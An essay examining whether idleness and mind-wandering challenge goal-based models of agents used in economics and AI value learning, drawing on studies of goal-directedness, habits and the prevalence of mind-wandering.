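# Idleness and Mind-Wandering as Challenges to Goal-Based Models of Agents

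## The challenge and the goal-based models it targets

A goal-based model describes an agent by its goals. Economists describe consumers who satisfy preferences, and psychologists describe people who set goals and work towards them. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people would want, often describe a human being as having values or a utility function that a machine could learn. These models are useful for prediction. Someone who knows that a colleague means to catch the 5.15 train can predict much of her afternoon without knowing anything about her brain. The models are harder to apply when people don't seem to be pursuing any goal.

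The same colleague is now on the train with a book on her lap, but for twenty minutes she looks out of the window instead. She notices a canal, remembers a teacher, wonders about the boiler and hears part of a song in her head, losing each thought before the next begins. She boarded the train to get home, but that goal does not explain why she thought of the teacher. Other goals are easy to supply. Perhaps she wanted a rest, liked the view, or was unconsciously sorting out her affairs. Any of these might be true, but it is hard to say whether they explain the twenty minutes or only redescribe them afterwards.

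The problem has a small place in alignment theory. In a 2019 essay, Alexey Turchin, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, listed the hidden assumptions in the idea that humans have values. Late in the essay he names some hard cases for value learning, the attempt to have an AI system infer what people value from their behaviour, statements or other evidence. These include idleness, random streams of thought and other states of mind without a goal, as well as art, religion, nostalgia and spiritual enlightenment. Turchin gives idleness one line, with no argument, and does not say whether idle people lack values or have them but fail to show them.

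The line supports Turchin's wider thesis that "human values" are useful descriptions of behaviour but don't exist as separate objects in the head. He argues that values predict behaviour poorly, because situation, mood, social pressure and chance also affect what a person does. Values also conflict, change over time and have no sharp boundary with the rest of the mind, and nothing guarantees that they are good. He accepts that a list of preferences predicts the behaviour of consumers in bulk well enough, but he advises safety researchers either to replace the idea of human values or to handle it very cautiously. Turchin and Denkenberger's companion survey, *What AI Safety Researchers Have Written About the Nature of Human Values*, gives some support for this caution. It covers 22 authors and finds that their theories contradict one another. Some place values inside the brain, and others find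 them only in what people choose or approve.

The assumption under challenge is common. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the dominant practice in the field as assuming that preferences adequately represent human values and that human rationality consists in maximising the satisfaction of preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and use preferences in their place. They trace this habit to economics, particularly revealed preference theory, which holds that an observer can infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. They built their sample starting from four well-known papers on training models with human feedback, a method that relies on preferences, so it may overstate how common the habit is in the rest of the field.

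### Goals, wants, values and utility

A goal, as the term is used here, is a represented outcome that guides thought or action, so that the agent tends to correct departures from it. For example, a passenger who realises she is on the wrong train gets off. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, add that goals combine with each other and with knowledge. Someone who aims to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury will train differently from someone who aims only to run it, and will start stretching after learning that it prevents injuries. They distinguish goals from desires, which may never affect behaviour, and from habits, which may not be rational, so by their standard a daydream about running a marathon is not yet a goal.

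A want is a desire active at a given moment, and it may disappear once satisfied, as thirst does. A value, or standing value, is a lasting disposition to favour some outcomes, which a person has even when not thinking about it. Turchin distinguishes wants from values in much the same way. A preference ranks one option above another, and a person can prefer tea to coffee while wanting neither.

A utility function packs preferences into numbers. It assigns a number u(o) to each outcome o in such a way that the agent's choices maximise the expected number. If action a leads to outcome o with probability p(o | a), the expected utility of the action is

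EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. Suppose the passenger likes a window seat best, an aisle seat less, and standing least. Give the window seat 1 and standing 0. If she would just as soon have the aisle seat for certain as a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the window and a 40 per cent chance of standing, then the aisle seat gets 0.6. Now multiply every number by ten and add five. The window becomes 15, standing 5 and the aisle 11, and the gamble is worth 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11, so she is still indifferent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory, proved that preferences satisfying their axioms fix the utility function only up to rescaling of this kind. Abel and Ho draw the moral that a utility of 4.3 means nothing by itself, and that the numbers have meaning only through the preferences they stand for. A utility function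 in this sense is neither an amount of pleasure nor anything the passenger has to consult.

A maximiser, which writers on AI also call an optimiser, is an agent that chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the version familiar from economics and game theory, in which the agent uses Bayes's rule to update its probabilities on new evidence and then takes the action with the highest expected utility. Maximising requires much more than having goals. People can pursue goals that clash, or drop a goal halfway, without having a single scale on which they maximise. In Turchin and Denkenberger's survey, Kaj Sotala objects that the utility-function model handles inner conflict badly and leaves out changes in values and a person's inner experience. The objection about inner experience applies directly to the passenger on the train, because nearly everything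 that happened to her in those twenty minutes happened in her head, and a function defined over her choices leaves it out.

### Three claims a goal-based model can make

People who use these models mean different things by them. The weakest claim, the as-if claim, is that behaviour can be represented as though the agent maximised something. Turchin and Denkenberger quote two alignment writers, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, as saying that economists since Milton Friedman's work of 1953 have insisted that people only behave as if they maximised utility, without computing it. The as-if claim is compatible with any account of how the mind works, so a utility function that fits the passenger's purchases summarises them without describing how the passenger chose them.

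A stronger claim, the predictive claim, is that goals best explain or predict what an agent does. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that an observer may credit a system with beliefs and goals when doing so helps to predict it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) made this measurable in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor, with cheese to the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. To test the hypothesis that the mouse is trying to get cheese, they derive a prediction for each level of success it might have, making each prediction as random as that level permits. They choose the prediction that best fits the mouse's behaviour and take the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual moves, which is −0.50.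 Predicting left and right with equal probability would score −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness with respect to cheese. This would be 0.69 if the mouse always went to the cheese and 0 if it moved at random.

A score of zero is hard to interpret, because an agent's behaviour may not reveal its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine the mouse in a maze with no cheese, where a hungry search and an aimless stroll look alike. The same may be true of the passenger. If she most wants to see her brother again, and he lives in another country, nothing she does between two stations need show it. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. The missing cheese is not enough to establish this, since an experimenter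 could add some and look again. Their point about how specifically to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse running at the cheese might be after this piece, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and its run fits all of these. Similarly, "to rest", "to look at the fields" and "to avoid the book" fit the passenger's behaviour equally well.

The strongest claim is the mechanistic one that the mind actually computes with goals. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* defines goal-directed action as behaviour that an agent selects and regulates using internal representations of the outcomes it desires. Predicting an agent's behaviour from outside cannot establish that it has such representations. In *GOALIATH*, a psychological theory of how goals select actions, Hommel (2021) points out that the goal an observer uses to make sense of behaviour is primarily in the observer's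 head. He cites the toy vehicles from neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg's thought experiments. A few parts, wired so that light makes the vehicle move, are enough to make onlookers see aims and preferences, even though the machine contains nothing one could reasonably call a goal.

An observer can also mistake goal-directed behaviour for aimlessness. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that misses its target because it is wrong about where things are. Its path looks aimless to someone with the correct map, but may be sensible given the agent's own map. The study therefore decodes a language model's internal map of a grid from its activations and checks the model's moves against that map.

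Some direct evidence in people comes from brain-imaging work that Hommel reports, in which participants made movements that brought up pictures of faces or houses. Brain areas that process faces or houses became active before the corresponding movement, so the brain was coding the outcome in advance. He grants that this activity might be a by-product that plays no part in causing the movement. Muehlhauser and Helm cite a finding that the firing rates of neurons in the primate brain encode the expected value of the actions currently open to the animal. Both findings come from moments when a subject was about to act or choose, so they provide little evidence about a brain with no task, which is what the dispute over idleness concerns.

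### The narrow test of goal-directed action

Animal psychologists have a stricter test for whether a particular action has a goal, developed around the work of Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Their paper *Motivational control of goal-directed action* (1994) examined how states such as hunger and thirst govern what an animal does to get food or drink. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, goal-directed behaviour must reflect knowledge of the relation between the action and its outcome, and the animal must desire that outcome at the moment of choice.

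*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes an experiment for each of the two conditions. To test whether an animal knows the relation between its action and the outcome, the experimenter trains it to press a lever for food, then starts giving it food whether or not it presses. An animal that had learned that pressing produces food will press less. To test whether the outcome's present value matters, the experimenter makes the outcome less desirable.

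Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes the standard form of this devaluation test. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, it eats the pellets and receives an injection that makes it ill, so it comes to dislike them. A control group gets the same pellets and injection on separate days and acquires no aversion. Finally, the rats return to the lever, which now delivers nothing. Because no pellets arrive, the rat cannot learn during this test that pressing leads to something it dislikes. If it presses less, it must be combining its memory of what the lever produced with its new dislike of the food. Such a rat was acting for a goal, whereas one that keeps pressing as before, for pellets it would now refuse, was acting from habit, meaning that the situation triggers the response and the outcome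 plays no part.

An action can shift from goal-directed to habitual control. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained mice to press a lever for a flavoured drink that became available at variable intervals. Some mice had two days on the final version of this schedule and others had seven. They then tested each mouse on two days, once after it had drunk its fill of the flavour it had worked for and once after it had drunk its fill of a different flavour. The two-day group pressed less when full of the flavour they had worked for, while the seven-day group pressed about equally in both tests. Repetition doesn't always make an action habitual, however. Bouton describes rats that still pressed less when the food was devalued, even after 66 sessions, because the signal to press led to food only about half the time. His explanation is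 that an uncertain reward keeps the animal attending to what it is doing.

Psychologists already accept that a good deal of behaviour has no goal behind it at the time. Habits are only a mild exception to goal-based models, though, because a habit usually begins as an action that was rewarded. The passenger's thought of her teacher did not come from any such training.

The test is also easy to misread when the subjects are people. In earlier studies, volunteers ate one snack until they were full but kept pressing the key that earned it, and the experimenters concluded that many had formed a habit within a day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still had reasons to press. They might have wanted the food for later, or been bored and had nothing else to do. The team ran a similar experiment with 107 students,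 using money instead of food, and turned one of the rewards into a loss. Most of the students then behaved as people with a goal would, whether they had trained for one day or three, and those who kept pressing were more often people who had misunderstood the change. If making one outcome less appealing has no effect, the person may have been pursuing a different outcome. To show by this method that looking out of a window has no goal, an experimenter would have to identify every outcome the passenger might be looking for and remove its appeal. It is unclear which outcome the experimenter would start with for a stray memory of a teacher.

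### The argument from idleness

Turchin's one line needs an argument to stand on, and the natural reconstruction has three premises.

1. A goal-based model of a person is adequate only if it accounts for most of what that person thinks and does.
2. People spend much of their waking lives with their minds wandering or in idleness.
3. In those states they pursue no goal.

Therefore goal-based models of persons are inadequate, and the values that anyone infers with them may be wrong.

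A working economist would immediately reject the premise that a model must cover most of thought and action. A model of rail fares has to predict how many people buy tickets and can ignore whether they then look out of the window. The premise has more force against someone who offers a utility function as a description of the whole person, as some writers on value learning come close to doing. Even then, "most" could refer to time or to importance. Twenty minutes at a window last longer than the few seconds in which a person accepts a job, but few people would say they matter more. And if "much" in the second premise means four waking hours in ten, a model that covers the other six still covers most of the waking day. The argument therefore works only if wandering and idleness take up a larger share of people's time, or if there is some other reason why a model of persons should not leave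 out such a large minority of it.

Researchers can measure how common idleness and mind-wandering are, but whether people pursue a goal in these states is partly a question of fact and partly one of definition. A passenger who reports no aim may have one that she has not noticed. Her wandering thoughts may also have a function, meaning that they do something that explains why minds produce them, even if she isn't aiming at anything. Digestion, for example, has a function, but nobody digests as a means to an end. A defender of goal-based models who points out that daydreams are useful still has to show that their usefulness guides them.

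The last step, from inadequate models to mistaken values, does not follow from incompleteness alone, because a model can omit idle hours and still be right about the rest. Mistakes arise when an observer treats idle hours as the same kind of evidence as deliberate choices. A system that assumed the passenger was a maximiser would see that she left a book within reach unread for twenty minutes, and might conclude that she prefers fields to novels. But she may have bought the book that morning and be looking forward to it.

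If the argument worked, defenders who had claimed more would have more to give up, and those who make only the as-if claim would have the least. Any behaviour is known to fit some utility function if outcomes can be described as finely as one likes, so idle behaviour could not refute the as-if claim. But its defenders would have to concede that a utility function fits idle behaviour only because one could be found for any behaviour, and that the model does not cover passing thoughts, which are not choices between options.

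A defender of the predictive claim loses more. She would have to grant that for long stretches of the day a person's goals do little to predict what comes next, and that some other description does better, perhaps one based on association, tiredness or whatever catches the eye. On the measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose, the passenger would score near zero for every goal anyone tried. The predictive claim could still hold for some episodes, since the passenger's wish to get home very reliably predicts where she will stand up and reach for her coat.

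Anyone who makes the mechanistic claim would have to explain what controls the mind when goals do not. One answer might be that goals still influence it, but more weakly. In Hommel's theory, goals act as criteria that favour some competing actions over others, and these criteria can be stronger or weaker. He proposes that a form of meditation in which people let thoughts come without judging or pursuing them weakens the criteria, making both perception and action less selective and more variable. If gazing out of a train window is a mild, untrained version of that state, goals are still part of the mechanism, and the defender gives up only the idea that some active goal selects every thought.

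## What mind-wandering is and how common it is

The argument from idleness depends on people spending much of their waking lives in unfocused thought. The usual evidence is a single figure from *A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind*, in which Killingsworth and Gilbert (2010) interrupted adults at random moments to ask whether they were thinking about something other than what they were doing. About 47 per cent of the answers were yes. Psychologists have since disputed both the figure and whether thinking about something else is the same as mind-wandering. The dispute about definition matters more here, because a person can think about something else purposefully.

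### Rival definitions

Most psychologists define mind-wandering by what a thought is about. The most common definition is task-unrelated thought, meaning thought about something other than what one is currently doing. Shelat and Schooler (2026) still use it in *The Costs and Benefits of Mind-Wandering*, their review of the past 13 years of research. Another definition is stimulus-independent thought, meaning thought unrelated to anything the person can currently sense. In *Mind-wandering as spontaneous thought*, Christoff, Irving and colleagues (2016) object that both definitions ignore how thoughts move, although to wander is to move without a fixed course. They look at how one thought leads to the next, and count a mind as wandering when its thoughts move fairly freely.

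Suppose a student spends a lecture planning a holiday. She settles the dates, then the fares, then the hotel, and when a cough distracts her from the fares, she returns to them. Her thoughts are unrelated to her task of following the lecture and independent of anything in the room, but they don't move freely, because she keeps them on the plan. Whether her mind is wandering therefore depends on the definition, and small changes to the case would change which definitions it meets.

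| What the student is doing in the lecture | Task-unrelated | Stimulus-independent | Freely moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a holiday step by step in her head | Yes | Yes | No |
| Planning it from a brochure under the desk | Yes | No | No |
| Brooding on a quarrel with a friend | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drifting from groceries to a joke to a camping trip | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drifting among ideas that the slides bring to mind | No | No | Yes |

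*Mind-wandering in China and the UK* (Du, Tolmie and Gordon, 2026) gives another example, of a cook who plans the next steps of a recipe while chopping. She is thinking about something she cannot see, but her thoughts are still related to the cooking.

The philosophical guide *Mind-Wandering* objects to the standard definitions mainly because they group together different kinds of off-task thought. Under these definitions, a student who solves her calculus homework in her head, one who can't stop thinking about a fight, and one who drifts from topic to topic all count as mind-wanderers, although only the last is wandering in the ordinary sense. The guide also describes a man on a bus who smells coffee, imagines breakfast, sees an advertisement for insurance, remembers to check for quotes, and laughs at a joke he recalls. His mind is plainly wandering, even though his surroundings prompted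 several of the thoughts.

The word "task" is also hard to apply outside the laboratory. An experimenter can say what the task is, but in daily life it is whatever the person is doing, which can be described in several ways. Irving and Thompson, in *The Philosophy of Mind-Wandering*, imagine a programmer on her way home whose thoughts drift to dinner, a line of code and a joke. If someone asked what she was doing while she thought about dinner, she could reasonably say "planning dinner", and her thoughts would then count as on task. If the passenger at the train window takes herself to be looking out of the window, then noticing the canal is on task, and a moment of pure idleness counts as focus.

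Some theorists add that a wandering thought must be unintentional, or that the person must be unaware of it. The philosopher Zachary Irving develops the idea of free movement by defining mind-wandering as unguided attention. Others think mind-wandering has no single essential feature and is a family of cases with overlapping features, with the drifting student as a central example and the methodical planner as a marginal one. That may well be how people use the word, but it doesn't help measure how common mind-wandering is, because a count needs a rule for the marginal cases.

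### Deliberate and automatic constraints

Christoff and colleagues explain the differences between these cases by what constrains a train of thought. People impose deliberate constraints by controlling their attention, as when someone at a dull lecture keeps bringing her thoughts back to it. Automatic constraints work outside that control. For example, a fly buzzing in a quiet library or an emotional worry can hold a reader's attention against her will. They define spontaneous thought as thought that arises when neither kind of constraint is strong, so that the content of each thought and the step to the next are relatively free.

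They map types of thought on two axes, one for deliberate constraints and one for automatic constraints. Dreaming has the least deliberate constraint, except in lucid dreams. Mind-wandering has somewhat more, and creative thinking has more still, because people alternate between producing ideas and judging them. Goal-directed thought has the most. Automatic constraints range from low to moderate in dreaming, mind-wandering and creative thinking. Very strong automatic constraints result in rumination or obsessive thought, in which the mind stays on one theme whether or not the person wants it to.

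The map puts the student planning a holiday at the goal-directed end and the student brooding on her quarrel among the ruminators, far from the drifting student. This matters to the argument from idleness because only the drifting student resembles the train passenger, who seems aimless. The planner is an easy case for a goal-based model, and the brooder's thoughts at least keep returning to one subject. Christoff and colleagues also note that spontaneous thoughts often reflect personal goals and worries, so a thought's position on the map doesn't settle whether a goal has influenced it.

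### Mind blanking

People who are awake sometimes report that there was nothing in their minds. Psychologists call this mind blanking. Andrillon, Lutz and colleagues (2025) review the research in *Where is my mind?* and find that people typically report it 5 to 20 per cent of the time, about a third as often as mind-wandering. Some people never report it, and children with untreated attention deficit hyperactivity disorder report it more often than other children.

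There is decent evidence that blanks differ from wandering thoughts. In a task that requires sustained attention, participants tend to respond faster than usual just before reporting mind-wandering, but they slow down, miss more targets and feel sleepier before reporting a blank. Seven earlier experiments, reported in *Mind-blanking*, also found that the two states differ in how they feel, how they affect behaviour and how aware people are of being in them. Munoz-Musat, Le Coz and colleagues (2025) identified patterns in electrical recordings from the scalp that distinguish blanks from both task focus and mind-wandering (*Behavioral, experiential, and physiological signatures of mind blanking*).

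It is less clear what a blank is. Some researchers ask participants whether they were thinking of nothing, while others offer a single answer that covers a blank mind, low alertness and drowsiness. In one experiment, Andrillon and some of his co-authors also counted it as a blank when participants couldn't remember the thought they had just had. A person may therefore report a blank because she had no thought, or because she had one and forgot it. Andrillon and colleagues suspect that low physiological arousal contributes a lot to blanks, since they become more common after a night without sleep. Intense exercise also makes them more common, though, and people resting in a scanner report them at a steady rate throughout the session.

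A moment when the mind is truly blank would be the clearest counterexample to the idea that a person always has a goal in mind. Having a goal means representing an outcome, and a blank mind represents none, at least consciously. But such moments are too rare to support the argument by themselves. They are also hard to detect with the usual survey question, which asks whether people were thinking about something other than what they were doing. Someone whose mind was blank would accurately answer "no", and researchers would count her as focused.

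### Where the 47 per cent comes from

The figure comes from experience sampling, a method that interrupts people at random moments to ask what they are thinking or doing. Unlike an ordinary survey, it doesn't rely on people remembering the past week or averaging over it. Killingsworth and Gilbert ran their study through an iPhone app, in the following steps.

1. Volunteers signed up on a website, said when they usually woke and went to sleep, and chose how many times a day they wanted the application to contact them. The default was three.
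2. The software divided each person's waking day into that number of intervals and picked a random time within each, with new times every day.
3. At each of those times the phone alerted the volunteer, who first rated how she felt on a scale from very bad to very good.
4. On a random subset of occasions she then answered the question "Are you thinking about something other than what you're currently doing?" She could choose no, or yes with the addition that the other thing was pleasant, neutral or unpleasant.
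5. Finally she picked what she was doing from a list of 22 activities.

The mind-wandering rate is the fraction of answers that were yes, of any kind. If the moments are random and people answer whenever the phone alerts them, this fraction estimates the share of waking time they spend mind-wandering. On average, people responded to 83 per cent of the alerts, which is high, but the moments they missed may have been unusual.

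The analysis covered 2,250 adults with an average age of 34, nearly three quarters of whom lived in the United States. They gave about eight answers each, nearly 18,000 in all, and reported mind-wandering in 46.9 per cent of them. The rate was at least 30 per cent during every activity except making love. When people's minds wandered, they went to something pleasant in 42.5 per cent of cases, something neutral in 31 per cent and something unpleasant in 26.5 per cent.

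The people in this sample owned iPhones in 2010 and had chosen to join a project about tracking their happiness, so they may not have been typical. The question they were asked is a bigger problem for the argument from idleness. Killingsworth and Gilbert begin their paper by equating mind-wandering with stimulus-independent thought, but they asked their volunteers about task-unrelated thought. A volunteer working out her budget in the shower or rehearsing a speech on the bus would have answered yes, and her answer counted towards the 47 per cent just as a daydream did.

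The number has also increased as it has been repeated. In *Not all minds that wander are lost*, Smallwood and Andrews-Hanna (2013) write that people spend almost half of the day in such thought, but in their abstract they write upwards of half of the time. They infer that anything that takes up so much of the day is probably normal and perhaps important. The argument from idleness makes a similar inference from the frequency of these states to their significance, so it matters whether the estimate is sound.

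### Objections to the figure

Seli, Beaty and colleagues (2018), in *How pervasive is mind wandering, really?*, doubted that people could sensibly answer yes or no when asked if their minds had wandered, since attention comes in degrees. They randomly assigned students to two groups and sent each student ten questions a day for a week. One group (108 students after exclusions) said whether their minds had wandered to something other than what they were doing. The other group (107 after exclusions) chose among five answers, from "completely focused" on what they were doing to "completely focused" on something else.

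The yes-or-no group reported mind-wandering 40 per cent of the time, in line with earlier studies. In the five-answer group, the rate depended on which answers were counted as mind-wandering.

| What counts as mind-wandering | Rate |
|---|---|
| Anything short of complete focus on the activity | 60% |
| At least an even split between the activity and something else | 37% |
| Mostly or completely focused on something else | 21% |
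| Completely focused on something else | 12% |

The 37 per cent is close to the 40 per cent from the other group. Seli and colleagues infer that people who have to answer yes or no say yes when at least half of their attention is elsewhere. If so, a rate of 40 per cent includes times when people are only partly absent from what they are doing. People were completely absent only 12 per cent of the time and completely focused only 40 per cent. Seli and colleagues conclude that a single figure for mind-wandering is not very informative.

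If the three middle answers stand for a quarter, a half and three quarters of a person's attention, then on average about a third of attention in this sample went to something other than the activity. This estimate is rough, because nothing in the study shows that students understood the answers as equal steps. It still suggests that the low figure of 12 per cent understates off-task thought about as much as 60 per cent overstates it.

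Results vary with how the question is asked. The psychologist Yana Weinstein reviewed 145 studies of this type and found at least 69 different combinations of question and answer options. In *The brief mind wandering three-factor scale (BMW-3)*, participants were asked six times a day for a week whether they were thinking about their current task, future tasks, personal worries or something else. They were off task 33.6 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 15.4 points, so one person could easily have been off task a fifth of the time and another half of the time. In *Human movement patterns predict task-unrelated thought*, Wong, Charles and colleagues (2026) still give the range as 30 to 50 per cent of waking time, which is a fair summary of studies where participants must choose between on task and off task.

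People may also under-report mind-wandering. Shelat and Schooler cite evidence that those who care more about making a good impression are less likely to admit to task-unrelated thought. This could distort comparisons between countries if people in one disapprove of mind-wandering more than people in another.

Du and colleagues found a difference in attitudes to mind-wandering between British and Chinese participants. They asked 17 British and 32 Chinese participants to write out the numbers from 1 to 400, a task dull enough to make most people's minds wander, and to note what they were thinking whenever they noticed a mistake. A researcher watching by video also interrupted them from time to time to ask about their thoughts, and the participants were later interviewed about everyday life. Three quarters of the Chinese participants described the effects of mind-wandering as negative, compared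 with fewer than a fifth of the British, but the two groups reported almost the same number of episodes, 1.75 per person in the Chinese group and 1.65 in the British.

This is weak evidence that the rate is the same everywhere. Du and colleagues warn that their samples were too small to detect a modest difference. The researcher also interrupted the British participants more often, and eighteen minutes of writing numbers is a poor guide to how often people's minds wander on a normal day. Du and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, using a demanding attention task, that found less mind-wandering among participants of Asian heritage than among those of European heritage. The interviews are more useful for defining mind-wandering, because nearly half of the thoughts people reported during lapses were about the task itself, such as how they were doing or what the point of it was.

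### How much thought moves freely

All of these rates are for task-unrelated thought. They would still support the argument if off-task thoughts nearly always moved freely. In *Is an off-task mind a freely-moving mind?*, Mills, Raffaelli and colleagues (2018) tested whether they do. For ten days they sent questions to people's phones, asking how freely their thoughts were moving, how far those thoughts were about something other than the current activity, and how aware they were of their surroundings. Within each person, free movement correlated only weakly with being off task, and assuming that off-task thoughts move freely would have misclassified over 40 per cent of the thoughts in the sample.

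Smith, Mills and colleagues (2018), in *Mind-wandering rates fluctuate across the day*, found another sign that freely moving thought and task-unrelated thought are separate. They asked 108 students up to 20 times a day, for five days, to rate how freely their minds were moving on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.6 at eight in the morning, rose to 4.3 in the early afternoon, dipped to just under 4 around six in the evening and then rose again. They found a similar curve for free movement in data that Mills and colleagues had earlier collected from 165 people. In the same data, task-unrelated thought increased as the day went on, and stimulus-independent thought had a sharper midday peak than free movement did.

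These daily changes are small, well under one point on a seven-point scale. Smith and colleagues did not ask what the students were doing, so lectures and lunch breaks may explain some of the changes. When they analyzed only the weekends, with a third as much data, the curve for freely moving thought kept its shape but narrowly missed statistical significance. Still, if off-task thought and freely moving thought were the same thing, they should rise and fall together.

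The similar averages in that dataset, 4.03 for free movement and 4.08 for task-unrelatedness, do not show that the two are equally common. A rating of 4 on a scale is not a percentage of time, and similar averages can come from different moments. Suppose that thought is off task in 47 moments out of 100, and that in 40 of the 100 it is either off task or freely moving but not both. If all 40 were off-task thoughts that stayed on one subject, like the holiday plans, thought would move freely in only 7 moments out of 100. If all 40 were on-task thoughts that drifted, it would move freely in 87. The real share presumably lies well inside those limits, but it cannot be worked out from the off-task rate and could be higher or lower than 47 per cent.

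Sheth, Doswell and colleagues (2026) give a more direct estimate for people at rest. In their study, *Phenomenology of the stream of thought*, 708 participants, mostly students, looked at a blank screen and let their thoughts unfold naturally. About once a minute they rated, from 1 to 6, how freely their minds had been moving and how much they had been actively directing their thoughts. Counting ratings of 4 and above, thought moved freely in 65 per cent of about 32,000 answers. It was free and undirected in 53 per cent, the combination that best matches the passenger at her window, and both free and directed in another 12 per cent. An example of the latter is someone who sets out to think about a weekend trip and lets her mind run over places to visit, whom to invite and what to pack.

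Like the rates in Seli's study, these percentages depend on a cut-off. They also depend on the instructions, since people who have agreed to let their thoughts unfold are likely to report that they did. When some of the participants explained their ratings in writing, about 60 per cent of the explanations used words for how thought moves, such as "drifting" or "stuck". In the other cases, participants may have judged by how often the topic had changed, without sensing movement directly. Even so, idle time evidently contains a good deal of deliberate thought. Participants said they were directing their thoughts in a third of their answers, although nobody had given them anything to do or think about.

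The premise that people spend much of their waking lives in unfocused thought is therefore well supported if "unfocused" means only that part of their attention is on something other than the current activity. That sense is too broad for the argument from idleness, because it includes the student who spends a lecture comparing air fares, who is pursuing a goal throughout. The argument depends on how much of the day people spend in freely moving thought. Thought may move freely around half the time when people sit in front of a blank screen, but most of the day is not like that, and studies of daily life have so far measured free movement with ratings that can't be converted into hours.

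## Whether a wandering mind is pursuing a goal

The argument from idleness also depends on the premise that people pursue no goal while their minds wander. However, what people want affects where their minds go. In one experiment, people who expected a quiz on the American states found their minds kept wandering to geography. The premise can still look true by definition if wandering is contrasted with purposeful thought, as it was in 1651 when Thomas Hobbes distinguished thoughts that wander, as in a dream, from thoughts regulated by some desire or design.

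Mind-wandering seems essentially purposeless, yet people's goals often cause their minds to wander to things that bear on those goals. Irving (2016), in *Mind-wandering is unguided attention*, calls this the Puzzle of the Purposeful Wanderer. Irving accepts that a purposeless process may still have a function, so the puzzle doesn't depend on whether wandering is useful. Regis had earlier replied, in a book on daydreams, that a fantasy someone later turns into a plan need not have begun as one. Irving answers that this underestimates the problem, because in these cases the goal comes first and causes the thought.

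### When desires cause thoughts

The puzzle is a problem for the philosopher Donald Davidson's well-known theory of action, which says, roughly, that an event is an action if the agent's desires and beliefs cause it. On this view, a woman acts when she opens the fridge because she wants milk and believes there is some inside, but not when she sneezes. Suppose the passenger at the train window wondered about her boiler because she wants it mended. Her desire caused the thought, so the theory seems to count the thought as an action, like telephoning the plumber, even though it simply came to mind without her doing anything.

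Irving counts this against the causal theory. Yair Levy, in *Attention and Voluntariness in the Wandering Mind*, thinks the theory can accommodate it, because its defenders already exclude events that desires and beliefs cause in a deviant way. Davidson's example is a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the man falls. A desire and a belief caused the fall, but the climber didn't drop him on purpose. Similarly, the passenger's wish for a working boiler could cause a thought about the boiler without the thought being something she did.

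This reply keeps the theory from implying the wrong verdict, but it doesn't explain why the right one is correct. Davidsonians say that desires and beliefs must cause an action "in the right way", and Levy concedes that the phrase is a placeholder for a condition that has proved very hard to state. Until someone states it, we can't use the theory to determine whether a given thought was an action. Irving's own proposal can be read as an attempt to supply the missing condition.

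### Goals that start a thought without guiding it

Irving (2021), in *Drifting and Directed Minds*, distinguishes two causes of mental action, motivation and guidance. A goal motivates a thought by making it more likely to occur, while guidance concerns what happens afterwards. Irving takes the idea of guidance from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that an agent guides behaviour if adjustments would compensate for whatever pushed it off course. For example, a waiter guides the stack of plates he is carrying if he would steady it when it started to tip, even if he doesn't balance it perfectly.

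The guide *Mind-Wandering*, which Irving wrote with Aaron Glasser, explains guided attention as a combination of proactive and regulatory control. Proactive control makes a person more likely to attend to what bears on her goal, and regulatory control brings her back when she strays. For example, a student following a lecture notices her neighbour texting, feels briefly frustrated, and returns to the lecture. The passenger has only proactive control. Her wish to have the boiler mended makes her more likely to think about it, but when a song takes her mind off the boiler, she doesn't feel that she has strayed.

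Under the 2021 version of the definition, a person's mind is wandering if there is no information whose absence from her attention she would notice, feel uncomfortable about and so be disposed to correct. The definition applies even when nothing disturbs her. A mathematician alone in a silent library is guiding her attention if she would have gone back to her proof after an interruption. The definition distinguishes four states that can look alike from outside.

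| State | Example | After an interruption | What draws the person back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate planning | Working out the fares for a holiday | She returns to the fares | Her goal |
| Absorption | Being engrossed in an idea | She is irritated and returns to it | Her interest in the idea |
| Rumination | Brooding on a difficult pupil | The pupil comes back to mind, perhaps against her will | Distress |
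| Wandering | Drifting from dinner to a joke | She drifts on | Nothing |

A person's attention can be guided without pursuing a goal, as in rumination. A teacher who broods on a pupil all the way home may badly want to stop. Irving allows that some rumination also has a goal, as when a teacher goes over and over how to improve after a poor evaluation. Since a goal has to guide thought, a wandering mind with no guidance at all has no goal controlling it. Irving adds that people are rarely aware of their goals as such, and instead experience some things as relevant and others as distractions, whereas the passenger at the window experiences nothing as a distraction.

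A record of someone's thoughts would not show whether she was guiding them. Irving points out that his mind could drift from composing a line for a lecture to musing that it is sunny in California, or he could deliberately call up the same thoughts in the same order to relive an example from his paper. The two cases differ in what he would have done if his thoughts had strayed from that sequence.

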